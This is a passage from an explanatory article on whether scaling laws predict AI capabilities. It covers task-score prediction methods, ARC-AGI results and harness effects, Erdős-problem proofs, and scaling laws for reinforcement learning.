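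For a second comparison, Lourie and colleagues used DataDecide, a collection of models from the Allen Institute for AI evaluated on 10 of the tasks in the original study. They measured the C4 loss of 200 checkpoints with between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. The curves for three of the 10 tasks looked clearly different from those of Gadre and colleagues. Performance on CommonsenseQA, which had risen and fallen irregularly in the original study, now followed a clean scaling law.

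The two laboratories ran CommonsenseQA differently. Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices and gave the model ten worked examples, while the other laboratory gave five. The prompts and model architectures also differed. Lourie and colleagues did not isolate which difference was responsible, but the case shows that an irregular curve can come from how a laboratory poses the questions, even when the underlying ability improves steadily.

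The opposite happened with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It had a visible trend in the original study but not in the DataDecide models, because those models' losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues say their results concern current practice and better methods may overcome the problem.

### Passing through the answers

One such method replaces loss on general text with loss on the task's correct answers. It predicts that loss from model size and training data, then converts it into a score. Lourie and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 among the models whose developers used a task-specific loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses a two-step method of this kind to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. It fits both steps to a "ladder"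 of small models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the two larger models used about 20 and 50 times the compute of the largest run by Gadre and colleagues, respectively.

This removes the problem with CoQA, because there is no separate validation text to choose. It is also closer to what is being forecast, although each new test needs its own questions, answers and fit.

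Converting answer loss to a score remains difficult because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, as the Mamba model's results on ARC-Challenge showed. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* identifies this as a reason multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss. A forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of specific wrong answers change with scale. The paper suggests that it may be possible to find scaling laws for wrong answers.

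*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a formula with only two constants described the results for models with up to 17 billion parameters. If such formulas hold up, some of the irregularity comes from using loss as an intermediate step, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about perplexity is weaker for the tests these formulas cover.

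### Predicting a score from its own past

An average loss also discards information, since two models can have the same average while one is much better on rare tokens and worse on common ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tries to use the whole distribution of token losses. The three people who wrote the 2025 critique all contributed to this paper.

Hu and colleagues' predictor, NeuNeu, is a small neural network with 19.5 million parameters. Its inputs are the probabilities a language model assigned to 256,000 tokens of validation text and the model's scores on a task so far. Its output is a range of likely future scores. They trained it on 144 DataDecide runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 training datasets, then tested whether it could use the first fifth of each new run to predict the rest.

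NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve fitted to each task, even though the S-curves had the advantage of being given the true future loss. NeuNeu's stated ranges were also well calibrated, with 77.6 per cent of the real scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80 per cent. When Hu and colleagues used NeuNeu to predict which of two runs would end with the higher score on a task, it was right 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the S-curves.

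The spread of token losses contributed little to the 1.6-point improvement. A version of NeuNeu given only the past scores achieved about 90 per cent of it, or roughly 1.4 points. Adding the average loss to those scores brought no benefit. A model's earlier scores on a test were the best predictor of its future score on that test.

NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training, and on larger models of other designs. The held-out tasks were probably similar to the rest. Nine of the 66 tasks are separate benchmarks, and the other 57 are probably the 57 subjects in MMLU, so 13 tasks picked at random would mostly be MMLU subjects. Even for a held-out task, NeuNeu's input included the model's scores from the first fifth of the run.

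This makes it useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run. It can't forecast a score before the large run has produced any results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's coding score. NeuNeu also covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and some of those remain hard to predict. On BoolQ it was off by 5.3 points, while guessing the average score from its training data would have been off by 7.0.

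### Poor tuning and equal loss

Lourie and Cho themselves, now with colleagues at Meta, offer a further reply in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that researchers often fail to find scaling laws for loss in small models because the models are badly tuned. The team fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested those laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

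Small models need this effort because few settings work well for them. Only 7.9 per cent of random settings brought the 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent for a model with 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 per cent chance of including such a setting for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger. A curve drawn through the best of four tries reflects luck as well as model size, especially among the small models, where most of the points lie.

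This convincingly explains missing loss laws, but it is much less clear how far it explains the 28 irregular tasks. The study suggests that these tuning problems also affect laws for task scores, but it still cites the 39 per cent figure and acknowledges that choosing metrics carefully cannot remove all the irregularity. Gadre and colleagues had searched 435 configurations for their small models, though only at 20 tokens per parameter, and used the chosen settings for their over-trained runs as well.

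The study then uses loss differently, assuming that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be. It calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence and credits it to Mayilvahanan and colleagues. It also extends the claim to models with different tokenizers, which goes somewhat too far, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the tokenizer shifted their curves moderately.

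If the correspondence holds, a laboratory can choose between two architectures by comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, without forecasting any task score. Suppose both are trained on the same data, and one reaches a loss of 2.5 nats with half the compute of the other. The two models would then have the same abilities at that loss, even if no one can list them.

Forecasting new abilities requires more, because when a model reaches a lower loss on that data than any before it, there is no earlier model with the same loss to test.

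## ARC-AGI and open mathematics problems

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far cover subjects that are common on the web, so they are weak evidence about the critics' hardest case, a kind of problem that is absent from the training text. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a test for that case, now called ARC-AGI. It is unrelated to ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which consist of school science questions. Scores on ARC-AGI stayed low for years while loss fell, then rose very quickly.

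### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score on a known task is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can get a system to perform well at any task they can prepare for, by building the solution into the program or supplying enough practice examples, and the score then mostly reflects their preparation. A chess program that beats every human can't play draughts until someone builds or trains it to. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, quotes his shorter version, that intelligence is a process and skill is its output.

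Suppose two programs both reach 80 per cent on an unfamiliar game, one after 100,000 practice rounds and the other after ten. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. By Chollet's definition, the program that needed ten rounds is far more intelligent, provided that neither had practised on similar games. That condition is hard to check, so Chollet designed a test that requires only knowledge nearly everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object, and kept the final puzzles secret.

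His argument applies to scaling laws. Pretraining is practice on an enormous scale, and a lower held-out loss shows greater skill at predicting the kind of text the model has practised on. That skill could keep improving without the model getting better at learning something new. We can't determine from the definition whether this happens in practice.

### A puzzle in words

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

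In an invented example, the first input is a black 10-by-10 grid with three grey bars on the bottom edge, 2, 5 and 3 squares tall. In the output, the middle bar is blue. The rule could be to colour the middle bar or to colour the tallest. In the next pair, the bars are 6, 1 and 4 squares tall and the leftmost turns blue, so the rule can't be to colour the middle one. The test input has four bars, 3, 2, 4 and 7 squares tall, so the answer is the same grid with the last bar in blue. The next task has a different rule, so memorising this one helps little.

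An answer counts as correct only if every square is right. Scoring this strict can make gradual progress look sudden, as it did on some of the tasks in the debate over emergence. Partial credit for the share of correct squares would be misleading here, because a program that copied the test input unchanged would get 93 of the 100 squares right without having found any rule.

### Years of larger models, then a jump

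According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and a yearly contest, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, scored about 10 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* classes GPT-4.5 as a base model, which answers in a single pass without extended reasoning.

In December 2024, two months before GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation per puzzle. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this kind of training or for computation used while answering.

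The table gives scores on all three versions of the test. Those for ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize's standard test set-up.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% and 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | early 2025 | GPT-4.5 | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
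| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | best verified score | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best frontier model | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

OpenAI has since published the loss of its base models on held-out text in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which allows a rough comparison with pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on OpenAI's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

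At the slower rate, the loss would have fallen by about 0.06 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2025, less than the gap between GPT-3.5 (about 0.99) and GPT-4 (about 0.91). Over the same period, the best scores by language models on ARC-AGI-1 rose from almost nothing to over 75 per cent, and a system built on a language model reached 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The loss alone would have given no reason to expect either result. The comparison is loose because some of the best scores belong to Anthropic and Google models, whose losses are not in OpenAI's data.

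Scores on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, rose in the months when OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times faster than before. Better pretraining may well have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from that of other changes in training by timing alone. Pachocki believes that other methods mostly draw on intelligence that pretraining has already produced. If he is right, o3 may have needed a base model with a fairly low loss, though GPT-4.5's score shows that a low loss was not enough.

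### Harder puzzles and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same grid format as ARC-AGI-1, but ARC Prize designed its harder puzzles to resist systems that had beaten the original by using more computation. At first, success on the original did not carry over well. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5 mini* reports that this small OpenAI model from August 2025 scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

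By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a task. The company Poetiq scored 54 per cent at $30 a task, using software that refines Gemini 3 Pro's answers. Accuracy alone leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

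In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no stated rules or goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished.

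In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both still scored below 1 per cent. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. It scored 99.9 per cent in a different set-up, and many people quoted that figure.

### One model, two set-ups

A game can last hundreds of moves, so the score depends on what information the model keeps between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game) keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models.

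Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7 per cent on the standard harness at the highest setting. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that only Sol's figure came from the standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9 per cent is also a real result, but it measures how well the model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it.

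Some of the earlier low scores on ARC-AGI-3 reflected the test set-up as well as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that Sol's score tripled with two settings enabled, one that preserves reasoning and one that condenses conversations. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

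In December, models still scored higher with the adapter than with the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report (Faisal, 2026), lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2 per cent.

### Low scores as evidence of a limit

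Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical in 2024 partly because of low scores on tests like these, which was reasonable at the time. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) went further. It argued that nothing in the design of neural networks requires them to combine familiar parts in new ways, so they do this only with the help of added techniques, and it cited the "persistent difficulty" of large neural models on ARC tasks as support.

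ARC Prize had verified a score of 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 three months before the paper came out, so the difficulty was already shrinking. High scores don't refute the structural argument, because reasoning training and adapter harnesses might count as added techniques. But ARC scores are no longer evidence that systems built on large neural networks can't do such tasks.

ARC Prize made a similar mistake about its own test when it expected, before the launch, that even a model that solved a game would need many more actions than a person. But in the adapter set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that works out how a game behaves generally plays about as efficiently as people.

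Forecasts based on pretraining loss would have got the timing of these gains wrong, and extrapolating from the flat ARC scores would have predicted no gains at all. The sceptics were right that no known law connected loss to these tests, but some of them wrongly took this as a reason to expect failure.

### Whether the puzzles are still new

Chollet's argument can also count against the high scores. If developers train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, the test becomes another task the model has been prepared for. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training and differ from the test puzzles, but they gave o3 prior exposure to the format.

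ARC Prize reported subtler evidence in its review of 2025. Language models receive the grids as digits, and by ARC's convention each digit stands for a colour, such as 3 for green. One model used the correct colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned colours, so it must have learned the convention in training. This doesn't show that the model had seen the test puzzles, or how much its familiarity with ARC helped.

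*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. A result from the 2026 contest supports this objection. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small is unlikely to have much general ability, so narrow preparation can evidently account for a good part of the score.

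Leaked answers are a much less likely explanation. ARC Prize does not publish its test puzzles, but it has to send some of them to companies' servers to test commercial models. The contest avoids this because entries run offline. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest in December 2026 with 91.25 per cent on private puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from her team, says the system used open-source AI without internet access. Practice on similar puzzles may still have helped a great deal.

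Preparing on the public games seems to be of limited use for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026), reporting on a mid-year stage of the contest, quotes one entrant's view that scores on those games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. Astra's notes also look more like rules worked out during play than like recall. It created a compact shorthand for each game's objects and controls and used it to plan several moves ahead.

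Scores fell almost to zero with each new version of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for current AI, so a low start and a steep climb are to be expected, as with ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that one network had misclassified. The low start is therefore not good evidence that models had learned only the old format, and neither it nor the climb is a good measure of how much general ability has changed.

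It seems that the individual puzzles are new to the models but the kind of puzzle no longer is. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games are small and closed-ended, with fixed rules. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is planned for early 2027 and will test the invention of new ideas.

### Problems nobody had solved

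Open mathematics problems rule out memorised answers more firmly than secret puzzles do, because the answers do not exist yet. Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for those that seemed hardest and most interesting.

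The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check the result. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, gives results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, outside the official scoring, and it solved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts on the five problems it solved.

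| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so none would have fit within the official budget. Most of the remaining problems got between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and every attempt failed. The official score of 3 per cent therefore partly reflects the budget. It may also understate mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

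Adamczewski and Bloom cite a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. The fixed list of problems matters because it was public before most of the solutions arrived. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved by anyone, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

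The models Epoch AI had tested by then could not have learned these answers in training, because their training data ended before anyone had found one. But in the terms used for ARC, these are new answers to a familiar kind of problem. Number theory and combinatorics fill thousands of papers, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions to open problems often recombine known ideas. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. Solving such problems is still far more than reproducing training text, and critics who expected models to manage only tasks with known solutions have to account for it.

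A larger result followed in November. Mowshowitz reports in his weekly commentary, *AI #196*, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. His summary does not separate Alpöge's contribution from Claude's, and one success does not show how often such attempts succeed.

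Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki as saying that OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for over a year. He said that answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another once OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This is some evidence that lower loss on code goes with new abilities in mathematics, though the model may also have differed in other ways.

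However, Pachocki, a strong advocate of loss as a measure of progress, says it was not obvious in advance that such abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Epoch AI's test gave no advance sign of such abilities either, because the four other models all scored zero, leaving no trend to extend.

### Unpublished research questions

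A mathematical proof is right or wrong, and Lean can check it. Much research lacks such a check, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by a team from Princeton University and other institutions, tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation, and the unpublished papers' authors graded the results.

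The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. Two questions are a very small sample. The authors may also have been harder to please because they were comparing the agents' work with an approach they had chosen themselves, though few people could judge the answers better.

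The study dates from July 2026, before Astra's release, so it may understate what newer agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models. Each task is part of a project whose direction people have already set, so these tasks are a much easier test than the two open questions.

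## Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

No loss curve predicted o3's jump on ARC-AGI. OpenAI trained o3 partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws to reinforcement learning. These laws predict a success rate instead of a loss, so the complaint about perplexity doesn't apply to them. But the success rate is still an average over problems like those in training, and improvements in it carry over unevenly to other subjects.

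### Learning from answers a program can check

In pretraining, the text supplies the right next token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it writes itself. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, describe a typical step. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward *r*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used method, then turns each reward into an "advantage":

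advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from all the attempts at that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it in any of 16, so problems far beyond its current ability are of little use. The feedback is also sparse, because an attempt may be 12,000 tokens long and is graded only once.

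Pretraining loss no longer describes a model after further training, because models from the same pretraining run can then perform very differently. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in three ways. The base model scored 14.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest. It scored 33.1 per cent after reinforcement learning on mathematics, 46.2 per cent after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and 63.0 per cent after imitating a larger model's solutions.

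### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law that covers this stage. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts that are right. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they found that

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the pass rate before it starts. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve climbs. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped.

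The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours, and the table is calculated from these values.

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. This was a fairly easy test, because the full run used only twice the compute of the fit and the model had already made 93 per cent of its predicted gain. The formula predicted a further rise of at most 3 percentage points, and the uncertainty in the ceiling, estimated from repeated runs, was about 2 points. A second run, with a much larger model, used almost three times the compute of its fit (45,000 GPU-hours against 16,000). By comparison, OpenAI's loss forecast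 for GPT-4 covered at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

The S-curve was still more accurate than a power law. A power law fitted to nearly the same part of the long training run predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 per cent, but the actual rate levelled off near 65 per cent.

The ceiling depends heavily on how developers train the model, whereas the irreducible loss is supposed to depend only on the text. In one comparison, doing the model's last calculation in higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches raised it from 0.61 to 0.645, and the larger model's ceiling was 0.71. Some training methods that looked better at low compute had lower ceilings. The law also assumes that training stays stable. The team's baseline method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which the formula cannot represent because its predicted performance can only rise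 with more compute.

### Held-out problems and a mathematics contest

The pass rate in this law is an average over 1,000 problems that Khatri and colleagues chose at random from about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept out of training. Like held-out loss, it measures performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. The team followed pretraining practice in using this measure and left a full study of generalisation to others.

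They also ran some tests outside the collection. Scores on AIME 2024 rose with compute, and a model trained on mathematics and code together also improved on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. But with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. This is the failure the critics describe, although larger batches avoided it.

The *IsoCompute Playbook* studies how to divide a fixed budget of attempts between problems per batch, attempts per problem and training steps. In experiments using about 120,000 GPU-hours, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. The team fitted these curves to results on held-out problems from the training collection, with the stated aim of limiting the effect of differences between training and test data. Models trained with more attempts per problem also scored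 higher on AIME 2024. This supports the advice to use more attempts per problem as the budget grows, but it doesn't test whether the fitted curves predict AIME scores.

Even within one collection, the number and difficulty of training problems mattered. With 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem, but with only 500, that many attempts led to overfitting and worse performance on held-out problems. Models trained on problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts lost much of their skill on easier problems unless the team mixed some easier ones into the training set.

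AIME problems are similar to the training problems, since both are self-contained mathematics questions with short answers that a program can check. The 2024 contest was public before the Qwen models in these studies were released, so their pretraining data may have included it. A higher AIME score is good evidence that a model has learned more than the quirks of one collection of problems, but weak evidence of how it will perform on a task that requires a different kind of reasoning.

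### From mathematics to other subjects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested models on tasks much further from their training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
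|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | coding | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench | planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | advanced science questions | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse | calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

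Mathematics scores rose for both models, apart from a negligible fall for Gemma on one test. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14, though a few of those changes were under a point. Improvement in mathematics did not predict whether a model would get better or worse at planning.

Training the models to imitate a larger model's mathematics solutions transferred even less well. It made Qwen worse on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma worse on all of them.

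Some of these changes reflect habits more than ability. On one ToolUse question, the trained Qwen model made the correct tool call, but then simulated another exchange and repeated the call, so its response counted as wrong.

The study explains the mixed results with a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that work on the training problems more likely to be picked, both on those problems and on others that the model represents similarly. In the limiting case, the model keeps only the favoured strategies, in their old proportions. Suppose that, before training, the model picks strategy A 50 per cent of the time on a new problem, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, that it carries out each one perfectly, and that training favours A and B. The success rate then rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent if only B solves the problem, but falls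 from 20 per cent to zero if only C does.

A similar fall to zero occurred on a coding problem that the Qwen base model solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot describe a model that invents a new one.

The team also tested the scaling law outside mathematics. They fitted the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less so for coding and planning. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the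 straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicts.

Estimated ceilings can be particularly uncertain outside mathematics. For the model trained on mathematics and code, the fitted S-curve had a LiveCodeBench ceiling of 48.5 per cent when the team measured compute in GPU-hours, and 38.0 per cent when they counted training steps. Both fits used the same scores from one run, in which the model had already reached 36.7 per cent.

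### New abilities or better odds

A sceptic might say that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. One way to check is to allow many attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A base model that can already solve the problems occasionally should catch up with the trained model when the number of attempts, N, is large. This happened on AIME 2024. Training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate with one attempt from 15.7 to 33.5 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 90.0 per cent of the problems and the trained model 83.3 per cent. The gap is only two problems, one of which the base model solved once and the other three times, so chance could explain it.

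Training on mathematics alone raised the model's success rate on the BoxNet task from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. The trained model therefore solved some problems that the base model had missed in 1,024 attempts.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared the strategies the two models used on 240 questions. In 12.7 per cent of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This doesn't show that the strategies were new, because a strategy the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44 per cent of the time. The distinction between new and rare strategies may matter less to a forecaster than it seems, because a model whose success rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in two has gained an ability for most practical purposes.

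### Toby Ord's argument

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly. He compared two of OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for compute used while answering. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, so a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would need about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 was consistent with this rate, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

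Ord then made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that using 1,000 times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times as much pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same improvement, a step of that size would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

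The first increases were cheap because reinforcement learning started from a small base. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that leading developers were close to that point.

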